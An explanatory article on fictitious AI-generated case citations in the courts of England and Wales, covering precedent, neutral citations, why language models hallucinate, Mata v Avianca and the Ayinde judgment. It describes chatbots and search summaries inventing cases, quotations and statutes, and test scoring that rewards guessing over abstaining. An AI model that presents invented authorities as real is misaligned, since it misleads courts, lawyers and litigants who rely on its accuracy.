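# Fictitious AI-generated authorities in the courts of England and Wales

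## How courts use past decisions, and how AI tools invent them

A fictitious authority is a case, statute or rule that someone cites to a court but that does not exist. Lawyers and people without lawyers have cited such authorities in the courts and tribunals of England and Wales since at least 2023, when a taxpayer, Mrs Harber, gave a tax tribunal nine decisions in her favour, none of them genuine. The High Court recounted her case in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), now the leading judgment on the subject. Many of the fictitious authorities came, or probably came, from AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hallucination is the usual word for output from these systems that is fluent but untrue.

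### Authority, precedent and the neutral citation

An authority is a past judgment, statute or rule that a party cites to support a point of law. Parliament passes statutes, but judges in England and Wales also make the law in some areas and develop it in nearly all, so much of any legal argument consists of showing what earlier judges decided.

A court's rank determines which earlier decisions its judges must follow. Lord Neuberger set out the rules in the UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce* (2016). Circuit judges, who sit below the High Court, must follow the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. High Court judges must follow the two courts above them and generally follow one another. The Court of Appeal must follow the Supreme Court and, with narrow exceptions, its own past decisions. Without such a rule, Lord Neuberger wrote, the law "becomes anarchic". Tribunals, which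 hear disputes over matters such as tax and immigration, have their own two tiers, the First-tier Tribunal and the Upper Tribunal.

A lawyer refers a judge to a decision by giving the names of the parties and a neutral citation, the official reference that the court assigns to the judgment. In the citation for *Ayinde*, [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), 2025 is the year, EWHC stands for the England and Wales High Court, 1383 is the judgment's number within that year's series, and "(Admin)" is the Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that hears challenges to public bodies. The table in *Neutral Citation*, from the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), which publishes the official Law Reports, gives the codes for other courts, including UKSC for the Supreme Court, EWCA Civ and EWCA Crim for the two divisions of the Court of Appeal, and UKUT for the Upper Tribunal. The First-tier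 Tribunal's code is UKFTT. A number in square brackets at the end refers to a paragraph. The practice direction in Inner Temple Library's *Neutral citations* gives the example *Smith v Jones* [2001] EWCA Civ 10 at [59], which means paragraph 59 of the tenth civil judgment that the Court of Appeal numbered in 2001.

The number in a neutral citation marks the case's place in a sequence and has no connection with what the case is about. A shipping dispute could equally have been number 1383. Nobody can work out a neutral citation from the subject of a case, so people have to look it up.

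Anyone can do that free of charge. The National Archives' website, Find Case Law, provides judgments from 2001 onwards, though not all of them, according to its *About Find Case Law* page. The main gaps listed in its *Courts and coverage* are judgments from the Crown Court, the County Court and the magistrates' courts, which do not routinely send them in, and rulings that a judge gave aloud and nobody transcribed. The other free collection is BAILII, the British and Irish Legal Information Institute, where a user can type the neutral citation into a box on the home page, with or without the brackets, as BAILII's *Citation Search Help* explains. Finding no trace of a recent Court of Appeal decision is therefore strong evidence that it does not exist, but finding no trace of a County Court ruling means very little.

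### Who puts authorities before a court

Solicitors, regulated by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), advise the client, run the case and file the documents. Barristers, regulated by the Bar Standards Board (BSB), usually come into a case through a solicitor, to draft the legal argument and present it at the hearing. Immigration advisers are a separate profession, regulated by the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA). They need not be solicitors or barristers to advise on immigration matters or, at the higher levels of accreditation, to argue cases in the tribunals. Some people hold two of these qualifications and so have two regulators.

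A litigant in person conducts their own case without a lawyer. No regulator oversees litigants in person, so only the court can respond when their papers contain an invented authority.

### Why a language model produces a case that never existed

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, none of which is labelled true or false. The model learns patterns from this text. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), contrasts two kinds of material. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent rules, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no such rules, so a model has no basis for predicting one unless the date appeared often enough in the training text.

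A case citation combines predictable patterns with arbitrary facts. Its format follows a pattern of two parties' names separated by a "v", a year in square brackets, a court code and a number. The stock phrases lawyers use to summarise a ruling are also predictable. But which number belongs to which parties, and what the judge decided, can't be worked out from these patterns. A model can therefore get the form right every time and the content wrong, and a reader can't tell a false citation from a true one by its appearance.

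Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's account, proved a lower limit on this kind of error. Take facts with no pattern to them, and let *sr* be the share of the *N* training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, a model's error rate after the first stage of training satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

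where *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data, which is normally a small amount at this stage. The subtracted terms soon stop mattering. For birthdays *m* is 364, and with a hundred million examples the third term is about 0.015. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues did not test legal citations, and their theorem gives no error rate for a finished product. Still, the application to law is fairly direct. Textbooks and later judgments repeat the landmark cases endlessly, whereas a routine housing or immigration decision may appear online once or not at all.

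Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but the scoring of most standard tests encourages guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that declines has none. According to OpenAI, its o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The two models' accuracy was nearly the same, but o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. OpenAI concludes that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The best recent models rarely invent law in at least one setting. In *NitiBench+ (2026)*, a test on Thai legal questions, two of them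 invented 0.2% of the statute citations they gave from memory, while some weaker models invented more than 10%.

An ordinary web search carries the same risk, since search engines now put a summary by a language model above the list of links. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration adviser had cited to the Upper Tribunal a Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*, which does not exist. He denied using ChatGPT to draft the document and guessed that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" without noticing. The three judges asked Google's AI the same question about *Horleston* in slightly different words and got several different panels of judges who had supposedly decided it. Every judge named could plausibly have been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time. Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues asked a chatbot three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given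 only if known, it gave three wrong dates. Their analysis also covers models that can search, which still tend to answer when a search does not settle the question.

A search summary may also be the source of *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a non-existent decision that a Crown prosecutor relied on in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that this is the Guardian newspaper's understanding. Such explanations deserve some caution because they often rest on the lawyer's own reconstruction. When the barrister in *Ayinde* raised the possibility that a search summary was the source, the High Court had no evidence to support it.

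### Five kinds of false citation

"False citation" is the wider term, covering five kinds of error, some much more work to catch than others.

The most obvious kind of fictitious authority is a case that does not exist. In *Bandla*, a former solicitor challenging his removal from the profession cited 25 such cases. Someone with internet access can usually discover within minutes that a case does not exist.

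Sometimes the citation number is real but belongs to another case. The barrister in *Ayinde* cited a homelessness decision, *R (El Gendi) v Camden LBC* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which does not exist. The number belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. A false citation can also use the name of a real case. In the second case before the Upper Tribunal, a firm of solicitors cited *Dzineku-Liggison*, a real decision made by the same judge who was reading the papers. The firm gave the wrong court, a number the judge could not trace and a ruling the decision does not contain.

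A reader has to open the judgment and search for the words to detect an invented quotation from a real case, because the case's name and number are genuine. Many of the real cases cited in *Al-Haroun*, which the High Court heard together with *Ayinde*, did not contain the passages that the documents attributed to them.

A real case that does not support the point it is cited for takes even longer to detect, because somebody has to read and understand it. Mr Zzaman, who argued his own tax appeal in 2025 with help from AI, cited genuine decisions, but the tribunal found that they did not support his propositions. Lawyers also misread cases without using AI, so this kind of error is weaker evidence of AI use than a citation to a case that never existed.

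The last type is the invented statute or rule. In 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons surprised a court dealing with an insolvency matter by suggesting that the insolvency rules contained a clear provision on a point that is in fact unsettled. SCC Online reported that the court could not find the wording, and that its first concern was that AI had made it up. In a milder example, the barrister in *Ayinde* wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide accommodation where the Act provides only that it "may".

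*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives a very similar list, based on documents filed in American courts. Four of its five categories match the first four here, and the fifth is a wrong page reference. The overlap suggests that the errors are due more to the tools, and to people not checking their output, than to anything peculiar to English practice.

### 2023 to 2026

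The main dates are these:

- 2023: *Harber v HMRC* [2023] UKFTT 1007 (TC)
- 3 April 2025: *Ayinde*, wasted costs hearing, [2025] EWHC 1040 (Admin)
- May 2025: *Bandla v SRA* [2025] EWHC 1167 (Admin)
- 6 June 2025: *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin)
- 12 August 2025: the Upper Tribunal's *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025)
- 17 November 2025: *UK* and *Munir* [2026] UKUT 81 (IAC)
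- 3 December 2025: *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*, the subject of Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases*
- Early 2026: *Elden v HMRC* [2026] UKFTT 41 (TC)
- February 2026: consultation by the Civil Justice Council on rules for AI in court documents
- May 2026: judgment on the solicitors AML Legal, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026)
- May 2026: Pinsent Masons' report of itself to the SRA, in LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026)
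- September 2026: a tribunal's ban on a foreign lawyer, described by Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*
- 28 October 2026: the hundredth UK case, suspected or confirmed, on the list kept by Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*
- 29 October 2026: *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin)
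- 26 November 2026: the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count for the year, in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026)

In April 2026, the international law firm Greenberg Traurig published a short guide for practitioners, *AI in the Courtroom*. According to the guide, courts refuse to treat unchecked AI material as a mere mistake, and the possible penalties extend to contempt of court and criminal prosecution. The firm considers litigants in person to be in a different position, particularly those who cannot be expected to know how to check a case. It also thought other courts might adopt the conditions in *Elden*, where a tax tribunal told a party to attach the full text of every case to its next written argument.

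That is a fair account of the spring of 2026, apart from one error and one omission. Greenberg Traurig dates the wasted costs order in *Ayinde*, which requires lawyers to pay personally for costs their conduct has caused, to the judgment of June 2025. D’Avola's *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not* correctly records that Mr Justice Ritchie had already made the order in the April case, [2025] EWHC 1040 (Admin). The June judgment dealt with contempt and referral to the regulators.

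Greenberg Traurig repeats the *Zzaman* tribunal's advice to tell an AI tool not to answer if it is uncertain, and to ask it about the weaknesses of the case. It omits that the High Court had considered the same advice in June 2025 and did not accept that either step materially reduces the risk. The court saw checking the output against an authoritative source as the critical safeguard.

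## Why a legal system built on precedent is exposed

Lawyers who write about fictitious authorities often say that common law countries are most at risk. In the common law, which began in England, past decisions bind later courts. In the civil-law tradition of most of continental Europe and Latin America, written codes are the main source of law, and earlier rulings generally guide judges without binding them. Greenberg Traurig describes invented authorities as an important concern in jurisdictions that "depend heavily on case precedents". *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) makes the stronger claim that citing a non-existent precedent would make a common law document "completely invalid".

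The stronger version is wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps the main international database of these cases, told the news agency AFP that some lawyers have won despite hallucinations in their papers, because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Star, 2026). The weaker version, that relying on precedent makes a legal system unusually exposed to fictitious authorities, is more plausible, though some steps in the argument for it are much better than others.

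### The argument from precedent

If the Court of Appeal decides that landlords owe their tenants a certain duty, that decision is law even if no statute mentions the duty, and a circuit judge has to apply it. Someone who invents a Court of Appeal decision therefore invents a rule that the judge would have to follow if the case were real. *Are you seeing things?*, by the law firm Leathes Prior, gives the example of an imaginary *Smith v Jones* [1983] AC 23. If a party cites it in support of an assertion, that assertion "may become law", whether or not the case exists.

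An invented case binds nobody, but a genuine judgment that relies on it can bind lower courts. If a High Court judge accepts the invented *Smith v Jones* and decides accordingly, that decision has a genuine neutral citation and binds circuit judges until a higher court corrects it. A lawyer who later looks up the decision will find it, and will discover the invented case only by also checking the cases that the judge relied on.

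Judges would seldom make that mistake if they did all their own research, but English procedure is adversarial. Each side presents its evidence and its law, and the judge decides between them. Solicitors must tell the court about cases they know of that are likely to affect the result. In *Ayinde*, the High Court repeated another judge's observation that the administration of justice depends on courts being able to rely "without question" on the integrity of those who appear before them. An appeal court in Utah took the same view in *Garner v Kadince* (2025). According to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it warned that the state's judges cannot check every case put before them and depend on lawyers to have done so.

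Some judges depend on the parties less than others. The Upper Tribunal pointed out that immigration judges are specialists and will probably want to read any case they do not recognise. In *Vechtel v Gershoni* (2025), an Israeli judge checked an apparent direct quotation from one of her own judgments and found that she had never written it. A judge who hears a boundary dispute one day and a contract claim the next has fewer such advantages.

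A false citation looks like a real one and no lawyer knows every past case, so, as Charlotin told AFP, the only way to know that a citation is real is to check it.

Failing to find a case does not prove that it is fictitious either, because the public databases have gaps. When an Upper Tribunal judge could not find four of the authorities in one set of papers, he considered whether one was a real decision with the wrong reference, and found that another shared its name with a real decision on a different subject. He then wrote, "I may be wrong in any or all of the above", and ordered the firm to identify the author. A careful reader has to rule out several innocent explanations before concluding that a case is fictitious, which takes far longer than searching for its citation number.

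This exposure does not depend on AI. The High Court knew of only one person imprisoned for putting a fake authority before a court, a barrister, disbarred in 2008, who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately arranging for someone else to present it. Forging a case used to take some skill and a willingness to deceive. A person using a chatbot can now produce one in seconds without meaning to, but exposing it takes almost as much work as before.

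### *Mata v Avianca* and the cost of one invented case

The American case *Mata v Avianca* best illustrates that imbalance. Roberto Mata sued the airline in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for decisions that would help. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document without reading any of the cases in it, and filed it on 1 March 2023.

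In *Mata v Avianca* (Castel, 2023), the order penalising Mata's lawyers, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened next. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. The judge also searched, without success. In April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce nine decisions. They filed what they said were copies or excerpts of eight, and described one as an "unpublished opinion". At least six of the eight did not exist, according to Charlotin, and ChatGPT had produced their texts as well.

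One of these texts, *Varghese v China Southern Airlines*, was supposedly a decision of the federal appeal court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers three south-eastern states. It began as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turned into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The court's clerk confirmed that no such ruling existed. Its docket number and its reference in the printed law reports belonged to other cases. *Varghese* also cited earlier decisions, and Castel found that at least five of them did not exist as cited.

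At a hearing on 8 June, Schwartz explained why the warnings had not stopped him. He knew of free websites where anyone could look up a citation, and he had searched for *Varghese* without finding it. "Maybe it's unpublished," he had thought, or perhaps access was difficult. "I just never thought it could be made up." Not knowing why a case can't be found makes a fair-minded judge hesitate, but Schwartz carelessly used it as an excuse to carry on.

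In a 43-page order on 22 June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. According to Charlotin, Castel also required them to write to their client and to each judge named in the fake opinions. He found bad faith, chiefly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after he questioned them. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

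Castel also listed the harms that fake opinions do:

- The opposing party spends time and money exposing them.
- The court loses time that it needs for other work.
- The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported.
- Judges and courts falsely named as the authors may suffer in reputation, as may a party to whom an opinion attributes fictional conduct.
- People become more cynical about lawyers and the courts.
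- A future litigant may defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is authentic.

Castel was concerned with the effort of catching a fake and the damage to trust. He did not list the harm with which the argument from precedent begins, that a court might adopt the invented rule. The Upper Tribunal raised similar concerns to his in 2025. Its judges wrote that citing a case that does not exist sends the judge who looks for it on a "fool's errand", which takes time from other people's cases. They also feared a loss of public confidence. These harms are substantial, but they arise when somebody notices the fake.

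*Mata* came close to showing how an invented case might spread. Lawyers representing Schwartz and his firm mistakenly listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief, then caught the error themselves. Castel attached *Varghese* to his order as an exhibit, with a watermark against citing it. Even so, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, loaded the full text and added links from it to further fake cases, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image of it. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times, by Lexis's count. Only one had cited *Varghese*, as an example of the danger.

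### Has any court relied on an invented case?

At least one court has relied on fictitious cases in a decision. In the American state of Georgia, a trial court cited two of them in an order refusing to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce. She had argued that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge, which is common practice in many American state courts. Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia set the order aside, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer.

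A woman lost her application in a divorce case because the trial court relied on law that did not exist. She got a new hearing only because she appealed and someone on her side checked the citations. The order was not a major precedent, since a trial court's order in a divorce binds only the parties. UNC Law Library includes "at least one judge" among the people who have cited fake cases or misrepresented real ones. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed Charlotin's American entries in October 2026 and found a few that concern judges.

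No equivalent ruling seems to have come to light in England and Wales. English judges normally write their own reasons, even where lawyers draft the formal order, so a repeat of what happened in Georgia is less likely. Still, a judgment that relied on an unnoticed fake would look like any other. It would be hardest to detect in the County Court, where a litigant in person may have nobody to check the other side's cases and the ruling will probably never appear online. The absence of known examples is good evidence that the High Court and the Court of Appeal, whose judgments lawyers read closely, have not relied on fakes, but it is much weaker evidence about the lower courts.

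### How easy the error is to catch

Anyone with a neutral citation can look it up in about a minute, and few other kinds of AI error are as easy to check as a fake citation. If a chatbot invents a conversation in a witness statement, the other side has no public register to search. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the Free Law Project, an American organisation that builds free citation-checking tools, describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Fake cases are among the easiest of these to detect. A system of precedent has to number its past decisions and keep them open to inspection, which makes citations easy to imitate but also easy to check.

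This is the strongest objection to the claim that a system built on precedent is especially exposed, and *Mata* supports the objection. Schwartz's search gave the right answer, but he did not believe it and ignored it. A legal system cannot do much about that by changing how it treats precedent.

Looking up a citation tests only whether the case exists. Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one that shares its reference, so a reader who checks only that the reference leads to a case would miss the fake. Deleting a fake case can also leave the invented law in place. In *Couvrette v Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case of December 2025 that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the fictitious cases from a document but left the statements of law that those cases had supposedly established. The judge called this a cover-up. Charlotin is testing software that finds hallucinated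 references, but does not promise that it will be free of mistakes.

### Invented statutes and civil-law courts

Fictitious AI-generated law includes statutes and rules as well as cases. The puzzling insolvency rule of 2026 was one suspected example, and according to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported non-existent statutes among the problems in English cases that year. In *Mahala Association v Clalit Health Services* (2025), an Israeli lawyer relied on fictitious cases and on non-existent sections of the civil procedure regulations and the class actions law. The court threw out the class action. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry out legal tasks, uses the example of a model quoting Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles.

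Language models seem to invent entire statutes less often than they invent cases. *Place Matters* (2025) asked three models everyday legal questions about places including Los Angeles and London. Statutes, codes and regulations made up 88.5% of the references in the answers, and case law only 1.4%. Only 0.5% of answers named a law that did not exist. The other hallucinations were references to sections that did not exist and wrong summaries of what a law contains. All three models named the same law about 40% of the time but the same section only 8% of the time.

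People mention a country's main statutes constantly, their section numbers less often and most individual judgments hardly ever, so the pattern is consistent with models failing on facts they have rarely seen. Where lawyers argue mainly from judgments, they need the kind of detail that language models are worst at recalling. This is probably a better reason than the binding force of precedent to think common law countries are more exposed. The argument has limits, since weaker models also invented more than a tenth of their citations in the Thai test of statute law.

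Civil-law courts have the problem too. Charlotin's database held 87 cases in May 2025, including some from Brazil, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025). Charlotin later recorded a July 2025 decision by the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg in Germany, in which a lawyer had cited a fabricated case, and a November 2025 Austrian decision, in which a lawyer had cited one fabricated case and misrepresented four others.

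These are invented judgments in countries where judgments do not generally bind. Lawyers there still cite past rulings because judges find them persuasive, so an AI tool can supply invented ones. An often-mentioned early case from Brazil is less relevant because it involved no invented law. The country's highest electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023, two months before the order in *Mata*, for submitting a fable he had written with ChatGPT.

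### The comparison between countries

At first sight Charlotin's figures strongly favour the claim of special exposure. In June 2026, according to The Star, his database held 1,600 cases from 35 countries:

| Country | Cases, June 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,116 | 70% |
| Canada | 173 | 11% |
| Australia | 74 | 5% |
| Britain | 59 | 4% |
| 31 other countries | 178 | 11% |

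The top four countries all belong wholly or mainly to the common law tradition, and together they account for 89% of the cases. The other 31 average fewer than six each. Lower use of AI does not seem to explain the difference. *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports a survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer of legal professionals in 11 countries, most of them in the civil law tradition, in which more than 90% of respondents used at least one AI tool.

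However, much of the difference could come from how Charlotin collects cases. He counts only decisions in which a court discussed AI use more than in passing and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools. To be counted, a case therefore has to be noticed, written about by a judge, published and then found. He told the ABA Journal that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

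State courts hear the great majority of lawsuits in the United States, but most of the recorded decisions involving suspected AI citations are federal. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found that Westlaw had attached its warning about such citations to 797 decisions, of which 645, or 81%, were federal. In Charlotin's database the federal share was about 68%. Federal and state judges both follow precedent, so precedent cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason is that federal courts publish their decisions more consistently, though federal judges may also write about the problem more often.

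Canada has about four recorded cases per million people, the United States and Australia about three, and Britain fewer than one. All these countries rely heavily on past decisions, yet their rates vary more than fourfold, so a gap between common-law and civil-law countries is weak evidence about the effect of precedent. Counts also depend on who compiles them. Lee's UK list, which reached 100 in October 2026, includes suspected cases.

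The number of new cases each quarter has also fallen while the legal systems stayed the same. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and by late November he had found 117 in the fourth. Some recent decisions may not have reached him yet, but he attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. His total by then was 2,334, which he did not consider many, "all things considered".

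The country figures don't show how much more exposed a system of precedent is, but there are two reasons to think it is somewhat more exposed. Common law argument relies on many citations to individual judgments, which gives AI tools more chances to invent one, and a judge who accepts a fake may create a real precedent that other judges must follow. There is no known example of such a precedent in England. The harms that Castel and the Upper Tribunal described are far better documented, but they affect any court that has to check what the parties cite, whether or not past decisions bind it.

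## The leading case: Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The leading judgment covers two unrelated cases that both involved false citations. In one, a homeless man wanted Haringey council, in north London, to house him. In the other, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and QNB Capital for £89.4 million. On 9 May 2025 the judges in both cases referred the lawyers under the Hamid jurisdiction, named after a 2012 case, which is the High Court's power to call lawyers to account for breaching their duties to the court. Dame Victoria Sharp, the head of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson heard the cases together on 23 May as a Divisional Court, a High Court bench of more than one judge. Two weeks later Sharp gave their joint decision, *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It was the first time a Divisional Court had considered lawyers' misuse of AI, according to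 O’Mahony's post for the Bar Council, *AI in law breaking down the latest developments*.

### Five invented cases in a strong claim

Frederick Ayinde had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure when he lost his home in May 2023. Haringey council decided, and confirmed on review, that he had no priority need for housing, although his GP had warned of a high risk of stroke or heart attack and written that he "cannot do without a home". He slept on park benches and sofas, and in July 2024 he had a heart attack (Ritchie, 2025, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*). A County Court judge overturned the council's decision the following month. The council then had to review his application again, and he asked it for housing in the meantime. It gave no proper answer, so the Haringey Law Centre, a charity, applied for judicial review on his behalf. In judicial review, the High Court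 examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

Sarah Forey, the law centre's barrister, drafted the grounds. Her first was that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house an applicant who is waiting for a review. It does not. Section 188(1) imposes a duty to house some applicants while the council first looks into their case, but under section 188(3) the council only "may" house them during a review. Mr Ayinde could still win by showing that the council had ignored his medical evidence or had acted irrationally or unfairly, and Forey's other three grounds made those arguments. She cited some real decisions, including one from the Supreme Court, and these five, none of which exists:

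| Case as cited | What it supposedly decided |
|---|---|
| *El Gendi v Camden* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin) | Failing to house an applicant during a review is a breach of statutory duty |
| *Ibrahim v Waltham Forest* [2019] EWHC 1873 (Admin) | The court quashed a decision because the council had not properly considered medical needs |
| *H v Ealing* [2021] EWHC 939 (Admin) | It was irrational not to house a vulnerable applicant in the meantime |
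| *KN v Barnet* [2020] EWHC 1066 (Admin) | Fairness includes a timely decision and accommodation during the review |
| *Balogun v Lambeth* [2020] EWCA Civ 1442 | Councils must treat applicants fairly during a review |

*El Gendi* shows how convincing such a citation can be. Its full name began "R (on the application of El Gendi)", the usual form for a challenge to a public body, which fits the "(Admin)" at the end. In *Why it is the very plausibility of AI-generated case law*, on his Law and Policy Blog, Green (2025) points out that the defendant is a London council, as a housing lawyer would expect, and that 2435 is a believable number for 2020, when the numbers ran to at least 3562. The councils' names are also written in different ways across the five cases, as they are in genuine ones. But [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin) is the citation for *R (Preservation and Promotion of the Arts Ltd) v Greater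 Manchester Magistrates' Court*, the business rates case.

Most of the invented cases were unnecessary. Mr Justice Ritchie thought that the argument Forey attached to *Ibrahim* was good and the medical evidence strong, and asked, "Why put a fake case in?" Green suspected that real cases could have illustrated the same points. In Nearly Legal's *The cases that weren’t* (2025), the housing solicitor Giles Peaker agreed, except about the supposed duty under section 188(3), for which no real case was available. *El Gendi*, the case cited for that duty, was the most dangerous of the five because a judge who believed it was real would have had High Court support for a reading that the wording of the Act does not allow.

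In October 2024 a deputy High Court judge gave Mr Ayinde permission to bring the claim and ordered the council to house him for the time being. The invented cases had been in the grounds since August, but the deputy judge, like everyone else at that stage, seems not to have noticed them. Nothing in either later judgment suggests that he relied on them, and the medical evidence gave him ample reason for the order.

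### The council's letters and the "cosmetic errors" reply

Nobody questioned the five cases for more than five months. Then a new employee took over the claim at the council, and on 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote to the law centre that he could not find them. The same day, Forey received requests for copies from Victor Amadigwe, the law centre's chief executive and the solicitor responsible for the claim, and from a paralegal who worked under him.

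In a second letter, received on 18 February, the council's solicitor explained that he had searched for the cases with a barrister's help and that they did not exist. He also pointed out the mistake about section 188(3) and warned that the council would ask for a wasted costs order. On 22 February Forey told the paralegal that she was going to meet a colleague and would send the cases shortly. She did not send them. On 4 March she supplied a draft reply, told the paralegal that she was still learning, and asked if someone could review it. Amadigwe approved the draft, asking only that "I" and "me" be changed to "we".

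On 5 March the paralegal emailed the council a reply written by Forey. It said that the errors were "easily explained", but that the lawyers were not obliged to explain them. Forey called them "cosmetic errors" and hoped that the council was not raising them "as technicalities to avoid undertaking really serious legal research". She promised to correct the citations before the April hearing, but never did. The council applied for the wasted costs order two days after the email.

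Peaker advises solicitors in this position to look the cases up themselves or ask the barrister for copies or links. The law centre asked several times, but it was at fault for accepting a month without a single copy and then a reply without an explanation. One visit to a free website would have confirmed what the council had told it.

### Mr Justice Ritchie's order of April 2025

The council had also behaved badly by never setting out its defence, in breach of a court order, and Ritchie refused to let it take part in the judicial review hearing on 3 April. By then the council was housing Mr Ayinde and the two sides had settled the claim, leaving only the costs to decide. Ritchie ordered the council to pay Mr Ayinde's costs, but he treated the complaint about the invented cases as a separate matter on which the council could be heard.

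Forey gave her explanation without taking an oath. She said that she kept a box of copies of cases and a list of what each had decided, and that she had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from the list into the grounds. Ritchie rejected this because *El Gendi* does not exist, so it could not have been among the copies. Forey also twice described the problem as "minor citation errors", the second time after accepting, when challenged, that the errors were serious.

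The council's barrister suggested that Ayinde's barrister had used AI. Ritchie made no finding on that, because nobody had cross-examined her under oath. But he found that she had intentionally included the cases, "not caring whether they existed or not", and he was sure that this was improper and unreasonable. He was less consistent about negligence. He wrote that the lawyers' conduct had been improper, unreasonable and negligent, but in the next paragraph he said he was unsure about negligence, though using AI without checking the result would be negligent. This made no difference to the order, because any one of the three grounds is enough.

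He assessed the council's wasted costs at £4,000 and ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. Earlier that day he had reduced the bill the council had to pay Mr Ayinde's side from about £21,000 to £13,500, mostly because of excessive hours. He now took off another £7,000 (£2,000 from Forey's fees and £5,000 from the law centre's), which left £6,500. After deducting the £4,000 in wasted costs, and leaving aside its own lawyers' fees, the council's net payment for a claim it had failed to defend fell from £13,500 to £2,500.

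That arithmetic gives some support to Green's complaint that the council made its application "mischievously", to offset the cost of its own failings. Ritchie, however, thought it wholly proper for the council to raise the matter and ask for an explanation. The dates support him, since the council first asked for the cases a month before it applied for money. Green also concluded that similar fakes are probably going unnoticed, because these came to light only when it suited one side. He exaggerates the role of tactics, but his conclusion still holds, because if the council had remained as passive as it was in 2024, the case would have ended without anyone looking up the citations.

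Ritchie ordered a transcript of his judgments at public expense and told the council to send it to the Bar Standards Board and the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

### Al-Haroun: a solicitor who relied on his client's research

Mr Al-Haroun alleged that the two banking companies had broken a financing agreement. They disputed the court's jurisdiction and also wanted it to dispose of the claim without a trial. Mrs Justice Dias gave them more time to file their evidence, and Mr Al-Haroun asked the court to reverse that extension. The two sides agreed that this request was too limited to need a hearing, but he and his solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors, each supported it with a witness statement that relied on many authorities.

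One of the court's judicial assistants checked 45 citations. Eighteen were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to Mrs Justice Dias herself. Many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the words quoted, did not support the point they were cited for, or had nothing to do with the application. The assistant concluded that the "vast majority of the authorities are made up or misunderstood".

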